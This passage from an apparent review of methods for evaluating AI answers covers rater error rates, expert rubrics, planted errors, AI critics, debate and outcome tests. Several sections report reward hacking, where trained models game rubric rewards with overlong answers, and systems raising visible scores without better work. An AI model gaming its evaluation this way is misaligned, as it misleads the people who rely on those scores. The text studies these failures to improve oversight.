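| In-house | ESA | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators | RATE | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The in-house raters used nearly the same procedure as the WMT raters but marked five times as many errors. The method therefore can't explain most of the difference, which must come largely from the raters, their training or the time they took. The study can't separate these causes. When the in-house group marked every translation two more times, the average scores became steadier but distinguished no more levels of quality.

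More marks don't necessarily mean more real errors, because there was no gold label to check them against. Even these two careful groups disagreed about a large share of the errors. The professionals marked 65% of the errors that the in-house raters had found, and the in-house raters marked 52% of those the professionals had found.

Scoring accuracy and fluency separately also changed how the human translation compared with the machine ones. It came third for accuracy, with 80.8 out of 100, behind two AI systems with 83.7 and 82.4, but first for fluency, with 87.1. Judging mainly whether the meaning survived would therefore favour the machines, while giving fluency equal weight puts the human narrowly ahead. Careful markers found faults that quick raters had missed, but their results didn't show that the quick raters had favoured machines in particular.

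The professionals earned twice the in-house raters' hourly wage and took about two and a half times as long, so each segment cost roughly five times as much. Such raters are also hard to find. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) reports that only two of 24 recruits finished a similar task, and that the same person sometimes marked an expression as an error in one translation but not in another. Having someone review and revise an existing set of marks may be a cheaper improvement. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that this improved ratings, even if an expert had made the original marks.

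Outside translation, raters need time as well as sources and tools. The programmers in the Stack Overflow study had sources and tools but little time, and they missed many wrong answers. An experiment that varied only the time limit would show how many more they could catch with more time.

### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, and the rater decides whether the answer meets each one. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, experts wrote yes-or-no criteria for each question, worth from −10 to 10 points, so an answer can gain points for useful statements and lose them for harmful ones. Other experts agreed with 93.9% of the judgements about whether the criteria were valid. A rubric is meant to make raters rely less on their overall impression. It is also meant to make up for gaps in their knowledge, because a less expert rater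 can use a specialist's list.

This works only if the criteria are precise. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites older research on school assessment in which raters given vague criteria interpreted them differently or fell back on a general impression. Precise criteria are expensive to write. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, needed 262 physicians. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked on each question in turn, at a cost of $44.10 to $73.50 per expert, or about $132 to $221 per question. An AI model could write the criteria for much less, but automated judges were about 27% more accurate when they used criteria written by experts.

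Experts can agree on a rubric and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, most of them given in pairs. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict they were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the disagreement rate. Most of the variation was specific to particular cases and had no obvious cause.

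Organisers can fix one cause of disagreement, which is missing information. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, the odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high as for a clear one. Real medical uncertainty didn't raise the odds. Physicians can evidently agree that an answer handles an uncertain question well, as long as they know the patient's situation. But missing information explained about 3% of the variation, so supplying it would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

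Kraus and Kroll divide the remaining disagreement into mistakes, which organisers should resolve, and differences of opinion, which they should keep and report. Two physicians who disagree about the maximum dose of a drug can look it up. But if they disagree about whether a reply was reassuring enough, a majority vote would hide that patients may differ too.

### When a system learns the rubric

A rubric can reward the wrong things even if raters apply it correctly. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored 24 AI essays and six student essays in Korean on a 100-point rubric. The AI essays averaged 18.35 points more, largely because of formal features and organisation. The student essays had the highest or joint highest average for creativity and natural phrasing, though the readers agreed poorly on those criteria. The total depends on how the rubric divides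 its points, so giving more points to creativity might have produced a smaller gap.

The problem grows when developers use a rubric as a training reward, because a model can then learn to satisfy the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical model that wrote four times as much after such training. It met more of the criteria that reward covering a topic, but did worse than the model without this training on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. When asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question. The same AI judge scored both sets, so the difference came from the criteria.

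Stricter checking doesn't fully prevent inflated ratings. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trained model could beat its untrained version when strong judges applied a rubric, yet lose to it when similar judges compared the answers without the rubric. The rubric left out qualities such as precision, relevance and brevity. Organisers can guard against this by keeping some criteria secret and having a few raters compare whole answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out some criteria at random during training and checks the result with a stronger judge from a different model family.

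### Planting answers with known faults

None of these methods shows how many errors raters still miss. Organisers can find out by mixing answers they know are wrong into the batch without telling raters which ones they are. The share of these wrong answers that raters approve is a direct measure of the false positive rate.

Crowd evaluations of translation already use planted items, mainly to catch careless workers. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025), about a fifth of each batch was control items, including exact repeats and translations with random words swapped in. Workers passed if they scored the damaged translations reliably lower and the repeats similarly. Only 42 of 225 workers passed when they read the translations, and 48 of 242 when they listened to them. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment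 of Indian Languages* (2025) discarded 14.6% of its rated items because the raters hadn't told good translations from bad.

Passing such a test shows little more than attention. The workers who passed in the study by Ul Haq and colleagues still ranked the human translation last of ten, though they were comparing each translation with a reference, which disadvantages good but freer translations. A sentence containing random words is also far easier to reject than a fluent mistake. To measure how often raters accept an AI system's errors, organisers need to plant that system's own wrong answers, and they must first pay for gold labels to identify them.

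Ji and colleagues used a deliberately bad chatbot to check workers, because a worker who gives everything a high score would pass a check that used only good answers. Each worker talked to five real chatbots and to one that picked replies at random from other conversations and garbled some of the words. In three rounds, between 30% and 44% of workers failed to rate the bad chatbot reliably lower than the rest, and the researchers discarded their ratings. Some of these workers may have been attentive people who found all six chatbots poor. When the researchers repeated the whole evaluation, the remaining ratings gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.969.

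A weak system can also serve as a baseline for interpreting stronger ones, as ELIZA did in the Turing tests. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested whether each model did significantly better than ELIZA. GPT-4.5 without its persona did not do significantly better in either of the two participant groups, so its 36% pass rate is less impressive than it looks. But the groups played only 60 and 73 games with ELIZA, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

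### Answers to a different question

Planted errors measure how often raters miss a fault, but not how much credit they give an answer simply because it sounds like a reply to the question. To measure that, organisers could show raters some answers that the same model wrote for other questions. If raters approve 70% of the real answers and 15% of the mismatched ones, the 15% is an estimate of how often charity and polish are enough to win approval when an answer has no connection to the question.

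The swapped questions would have to be similar, such as two questions about different database indexes, because raters notice answers to unrelated requests. Organisers would also have to remove any swapped answers that happened to be right, which could be half of them for yes-or-no questions. Apart from these checks, the control takes little work because the answers already exist.

This is still only a proposed way to measure charity towards AI answers. Garfinkel used the same idea in his random counsellor experiment with people seeking advice, and Ji and colleagues used mismatched replies only to filter out workers. The closest tests of AI text use placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no useful information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that researchers seldom include them, and cites several studies in which they increased people's trust in a system or agreement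 with it. In its own work on chess puzzles, however, people did significantly better on tests after useful explanations than after placebo ones, so this control can also show that an AI's text has value.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of electricity forecasts, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as stand-ins for human judges. Explanations written for a different forecast raised the judges' confidence about as much as the real ones, and the real ones didn't make their verdicts more accurate. The experiment still needs to be repeated with human raters.

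### Correcting the approval rate

Once organisers know their raters' error rates, they can correct the results by rearranging the approval formula:

approval = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p, the share of correct answers, gives

approval = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

and subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing gives

p = (approval − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI models that grade answers, and it works the same way for human raters. The estimator assumes that raters do better than guessing, so TPR must be higher than FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes.

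With an approval rate of 0.72, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.45, the estimate is 0.27 / 0.45 = 0.60, which is the first model's true accuracy in the earlier example. The second model was equally accurate, but its more convincing errors raised its approval rate to 0.80. An organiser who reuses the first model's FPR of 0.45 gets an estimate of 0.35 / 0.45, or about 0.78. With the second model's own FPR of 0.65, the estimate is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60.

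Reusing the old rate is worse than making no correction. The uncorrected ratings put the second model 8 points ahead of an equally accurate rival, and the faulty correction puts it 18 points ahead. The 8 points come from convincing errors, which the formula counts as correct answers and divides by 0.45. The raters' error rates therefore have to be measured separately for each model, and again after any further training.

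*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data, with AI judges. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval, 19 to 49). Human graders' reliability can also depend on which model they are grading. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians graded the same medical answers. The groups agreed poorly on 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the best agreement, but on more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

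Measuring the rates separately removes the bias but can leave a very uncertain estimate. With 500 ratings, chance can move an approval rate of 0.80 by about 3.5 points either way, and dividing by 0.25 turns this into 14 points. If the FPR of 0.65 comes from 100 planted errors, its margin of error could shift the estimate by another 15 points. For the lay readers of medical answers, the divisor would be only 0.95 − 0.87 = 0.08, so every error in the approval rate would grow more than twelvefold, and no formula could recover much from their ratings.

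Fiedler got steadier results from a method called PPI++, which starts with the gold labels:

estimate = accuracy in the gold sample + λ × (approval of all answers − approval in the gold sample)

Suppose experts check 100 of a model's answers and find 58% correct, while raters approve 70% of those 100 and 72% of the full set. The full set seems slightly better than the sample, so the method adds a fraction, λ, of the 2-point difference to the experts' 58%. λ depends on how informative the ratings are. Here it would be about 0.5, giving an estimate of 59%. If the raters couldn't tell right from wrong, λ would be close to 0 and the estimate would stay at 58%. Even this method put Gemma about 15 points ahead in biology instead of 4.8, because the judge was so poor at assessing Gemma's answers.

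Both corrections treat the gold labels as true. On questions like HealthBench's, where physicians disagree on more than a fifth of cases, a different panel would change the error rates and therefore the corrected score. An organiser can calculate the corrected score using each panel's labels and publish the range.

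## AI help for evaluators, and tests that do not rest on impressions

An evaluator who can't find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it once someone points it out. Researchers have therefore tried giving evaluators an AI critic, a pair of AI debaters or an AI explanation. This help is also AI output, so it can be as wrong and as persuasive as the answer. Some tests score an outcome, such as whether a program works, instead of an evaluator's impression.

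### Critics that look for flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained at OpenAI to criticise summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the kingdom was part of a video game.

To test whether such critiques help people, the researchers asked some labellers to write summaries with a hidden flaw. Other labellers then listed every fault they could find, alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques on screen. They found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The summaries' writers judged 73% of the criticisms valid when labellers worked alone and 71% when they had help, so the extra criticisms were not mostly false alarms. On ordinary summaries written by the model, help also lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.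 The models also seemed to detect some flaws that their critiques did not mention, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed the programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether a file's path started with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass.

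CriticGPT also complained about trivial matters and reported bugs that didn't exist, and it did both more often than people. When contractors edited its critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false reports. The researchers could also adjust the balance directly. The system generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised

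A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and report more false ones. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would most help the people who produce training data.

The best balance depends partly on how often the answers are wrong. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones. If 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it objects to 360 wrong answers and 180 correct ones, so two-thirds of its objections are justified. If a better model gets only 50 wrong, the same critic objects to 45 wrong answers and 285 correct ones, so about one objection in seven is justified. A reviewer who finds that most objections are unjustified will probably start to ignore the critic or mark good answers down because of its objections.

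McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers from real training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When people reviewed the answers it flagged, along with its critiques, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a critique may have convinced some reviewers of a fault that wasn't there. Still, it suggests that a fair number of bad answers had entered the data rated as flawless.

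If every rater uses the same critic, they may all make the same mistakes, which a majority vote would not cancel. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic can remove some human biases while adding new, consistent ones.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

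In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI debate helps judges answer questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. Debaters could quote from it, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges chose correctly 60% of the time with no help, 78% with the adviser and 88% after a debate. People who can read the stories score about 89% on questions this hard.

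The researchers then selected for persuasiveness, using AI judges. More persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the selection than its opponent did. For training on human approval, this suggests that rewarding persuasion does less harm when an equally persuasive opponent argues the other side.

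Khan and colleagues caution that their result depends on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. Two later studies tested debates with no hidden text to quote from. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known topics in science and technology. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

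The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. The baseline for the story questions is the accuracy of separate judges who had no help. For the other questions, it is the same judges' accuracy before they had help.

| Questions and judges | Change with one adviser | Change with debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human judges | +18 | +28 | 88% |
| Stories, AI judges | +6 | +28 | 76% |
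| COVID-19 claims, human judges | −1.3 | +6.9 | 70.1% |
| Science and technology, human judges | −2.5 | +16.3 | 57.6% |

Debate beat the single adviser every time. But the judges in the last row chose between two options, so guessing would have given them 50% accuracy. The percentages imply about 92 judges and a margin of error of about 10 points, so their final accuracy may have been no better than chance. Their accuracy started at 41%, and debate corrected some of their false beliefs but did not make them reliable.

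The lower accuracy fits the warning about quotations but doesn't prove it, because the judges also differed. Those in the story debates had passed a training phase and a selection test. The 507 people in the study by Carro and colleagues were online volunteers, and those who judged debates on their own read only one each.

Pooling the volunteers' verdicts helped. With more weight given to confident judges, pooled accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

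### Explanations, and arguments for both sides

Most users get only an explanation from the system that gave the answer, without a critic or a debate. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowd workers check factual claims with the help of either a language model's explanations or a search engine. People with explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. The researchers then had the model argue for and against each claim. Seeing both sides reduced this over-reliance, but people still did not do significantly better than with the search engine.

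Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found a similar trade-off. They gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an OpenAI model whose own answers were right on three of every four questions, and they knew it was right most of the time. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

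Those who had seen both sides did better when the model was wrong. But overall they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and the study found no significant benefit. Either group could have scored 75% by copying the model's answer every time. The arguments made people less willing in general to move towards the model's answer, and when a model is usually right, people who are more cautious in this way miss some correct answers as well as avoiding wrong ones.

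In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. People tend to favour information that supports what they already believe, so someone who starts from the model's answer may search for reasons to accept it. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results and concluded that its participants had probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

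### Whether AI judges avoid human errors

An AI judge doesn't get tired and may know more than a crowd worker. In the study by Carro and colleagues, five commercial models were right on about 85% to 93% of the questions before any debate, far more than the volunteers were. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people.

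Models that knew more were still sometimes misled by bad arguments. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. None of the three open models improved significantly.

AI judges also respond to surface cues. Researchers have found that they favour longer answers, are influenced by the order of the answers, and prefer their own writing. Khan and colleagues had to limit the length of arguments and run each debate twice, reversing the speakers' order the second time. The 2025 comparison of reward models and raters found that flattery can sway AI judges too.

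AI judges still miss bad replies when differences in style are removed. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice when an assistant misuses what a user has told it. For instance, a user who at first insists on an online-only option may later accept a partly in-person one, and a good reply should take the change into account. The researchers matched good and bad replies for style, completeness and factual correctness. Human annotators recognised 94.4% of the replies that neglected relevant information about the user, while the best AI judge recognised 63.9%. Highlighting the relevant part of the conversation helped the AI judges only slightly, so their main difficulty seems to have been working out what the information implied for the reply.

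Developers often ask a model to check its own output, but a model can easily approve a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake again when checking. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models create something and then judge whether it met the original instruction. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was the right answer, then choose a different answer when asked to solve it. On medical cases, the models that agreed with themselves more often were more likely to repeat mistakes that physicians had identified, though ten models are too few to establish a cause.

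### Judging research proposals

Research proposals have no answer key, which makes them a hard test for AI judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

The researchers had trouble agreeing with one another. Before discussion, their preferences matched 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68%, counting only judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

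The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and the worst agreed on 41%. There were so few pairs that nearly all the scores were consistent with guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' failures had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right.

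One reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion site, objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both scores, but the test would still measure agreement with researchers' opinions. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels also come from reviewers' scores.

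*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports that an AI judge can give scores close to the human average and still fail to rank proposals as people do. AI judges were closest to people on clarity and detail, and further from them on novelty and feasibility, which require expertise to judge.

### Tests that score the outcome

For some tasks, evaluators can use a test instead of judging how good an answer looks. For example, they can check whether a program passes a test. Developers often keep some tests hidden from the AI system, because a system that can see its score may improve the score without improving the work.

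This can happen by chance alone, for the same reason that the best of several private entries on Chatbot Arena tends to score too high. Bespoke Labs built AutoResearchExam to separate real progress from a lucky or overfitted score. Agents spend up to 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning tasks, trying to improve a visible score. A private test measures how quickly they find solutions that also work on unseen data. The models' ranking changed with the time allowed, so even an objective score depends on the organisers' choices.

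Hidden tests protect against this only while they stay hidden. A developer who keeps submitting new versions and picks the one that scores best on the hidden tests has turned them into visible ones. The tests also cover only what their writers thought of.

An outcome test can be much larger than a set of short checks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and deliberately planted no route into it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the exercise tests whether a model can find and exploit an attack path by itself, and that both models solved it. A model that confidently reported a break-in without achieving one would have received no credit. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what the public versions will do for a user.

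Measurements of real use take longer but are closer to what people care about. For example, the recorded times in METR's 2025 trial contradicted the developers' belief that AI had made them faster. A company with a customer service chatbot could count how many customers come back with the same problem, instead of asking whether they liked the reply. But that number would also fall if the chatbot made the company harder to contact, so someone has to check that a drop reflects better help.

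### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics has the strictest outcome test. Someone writes the proof in Lean or a similar language, and a computer checks every step. Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and results already proved. A proof that appeals to "standard arguments" at the hardest point, as some in First Proof did, fails unless those arguments are supplied too. Eloquence and apparent care do not affect the result, and Lean cannot partly approve a proof as First Proof's referees could.

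People must still confirm that the final theorem means what they think it means. Take the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It says that, apart from a known family of exceptions, every zero of the function has a real part of exactly 1/2. The most familiar formula for the function is

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

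where s is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. The sum settles on a value only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there. If someone wrote the hypothesis in Lean for that region alone, it would be true for the trivial reason that there were no zeros to check. Lean would accept a short proof, and nothing would stop its writer from naming the theorem "Riemann hypothesis". A correct version has to use the extended definition of the function, which covers the region where the zeros are.

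They also need to check that the proof uses only the usual axioms, since an extra assumption could include the conclusion. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. The checking program could have a bug, so it is a good idea to run independent checkers.

These tasks are usually far easier than refereeing a whole proof, because the statement and its definitions tend to be much shorter. For the Riemann hypothesis, people can also compare a new version of the statement with the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. New research often lacks such a reference, which makes a faulty definition, like the one in the 2026 Lean project, harder to notice.

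A checked proof also does not show whether the theorem is interesting, and it may not help anyone understand why the theorem is true. Mathematicians still depend on each other's judgement for both.

### When there is no quick outcome

It may take years to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile, so researchers look for an earlier measure. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper collects citations, but cautions that this measure may be flawed. A paper on a fashionable topic can collect citations quickly whether or not it leads to useful research.

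*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead checks whether AI agents anticipate the problems and methods that researchers choose in later papers. It states that a close match doesn't imply better research. A valuable idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss, just like a bad one. To find out which kind of miss was more common, experts judged unmatched proposals without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers. This supports the view that the AI agents were behind human researchers, but it relies on the expert impressions that the comparison with later papers was meant to replace.

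Many tests of AI research avoid relying on impressions by fixing the goal in advance. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) points out that tests which ask agents to improve a given number leave out the step of choosing a hypothesis. It describes an alternative, called shadow evaluation, in which researchers grade an AI system's work on questions they spent months on for their own paper. Few people are better qualified to judge that work, but they may favor their own approach, and the first sample covered only five runs on two papers. Carrying out research ideas gives better evidence than reading them, but the study that did this still used another set of reviewers' scores as its final measure of success.
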